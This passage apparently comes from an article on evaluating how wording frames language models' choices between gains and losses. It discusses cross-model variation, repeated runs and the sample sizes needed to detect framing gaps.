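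An evaluator should report results for gains and losses separately, using the same kind of test for each, which STEER does not appear to do. They should also test the model and task that people will use. Wang and Zhang found that susceptibility to wording varied drastically across 11 model families, and in the July study of three tasks, responsiveness to danger in one task didn't predict responsiveness in another.

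Repeating each question shows whether a difference in answers comes from the wording or from chance. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to be more decisive, so a few runs may be enough to show what such a model prefers under one wording. With a less decisive model, a few runs can mislead. Even a model that picked between two options at random would give the same answer in all five of five runs about one time in 16.

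Measuring a framing gap takes many more runs. If a model's choices are fairly evenly split, an evaluator needs roughly 70 runs per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 24 points, the size DeKay found in people, and about 400 for a gap of 10 points. With 20 runs per wording, the number Wang and Zhang used for each prompt, a test of a single model would reliably detect only gaps of about 40 points or more.
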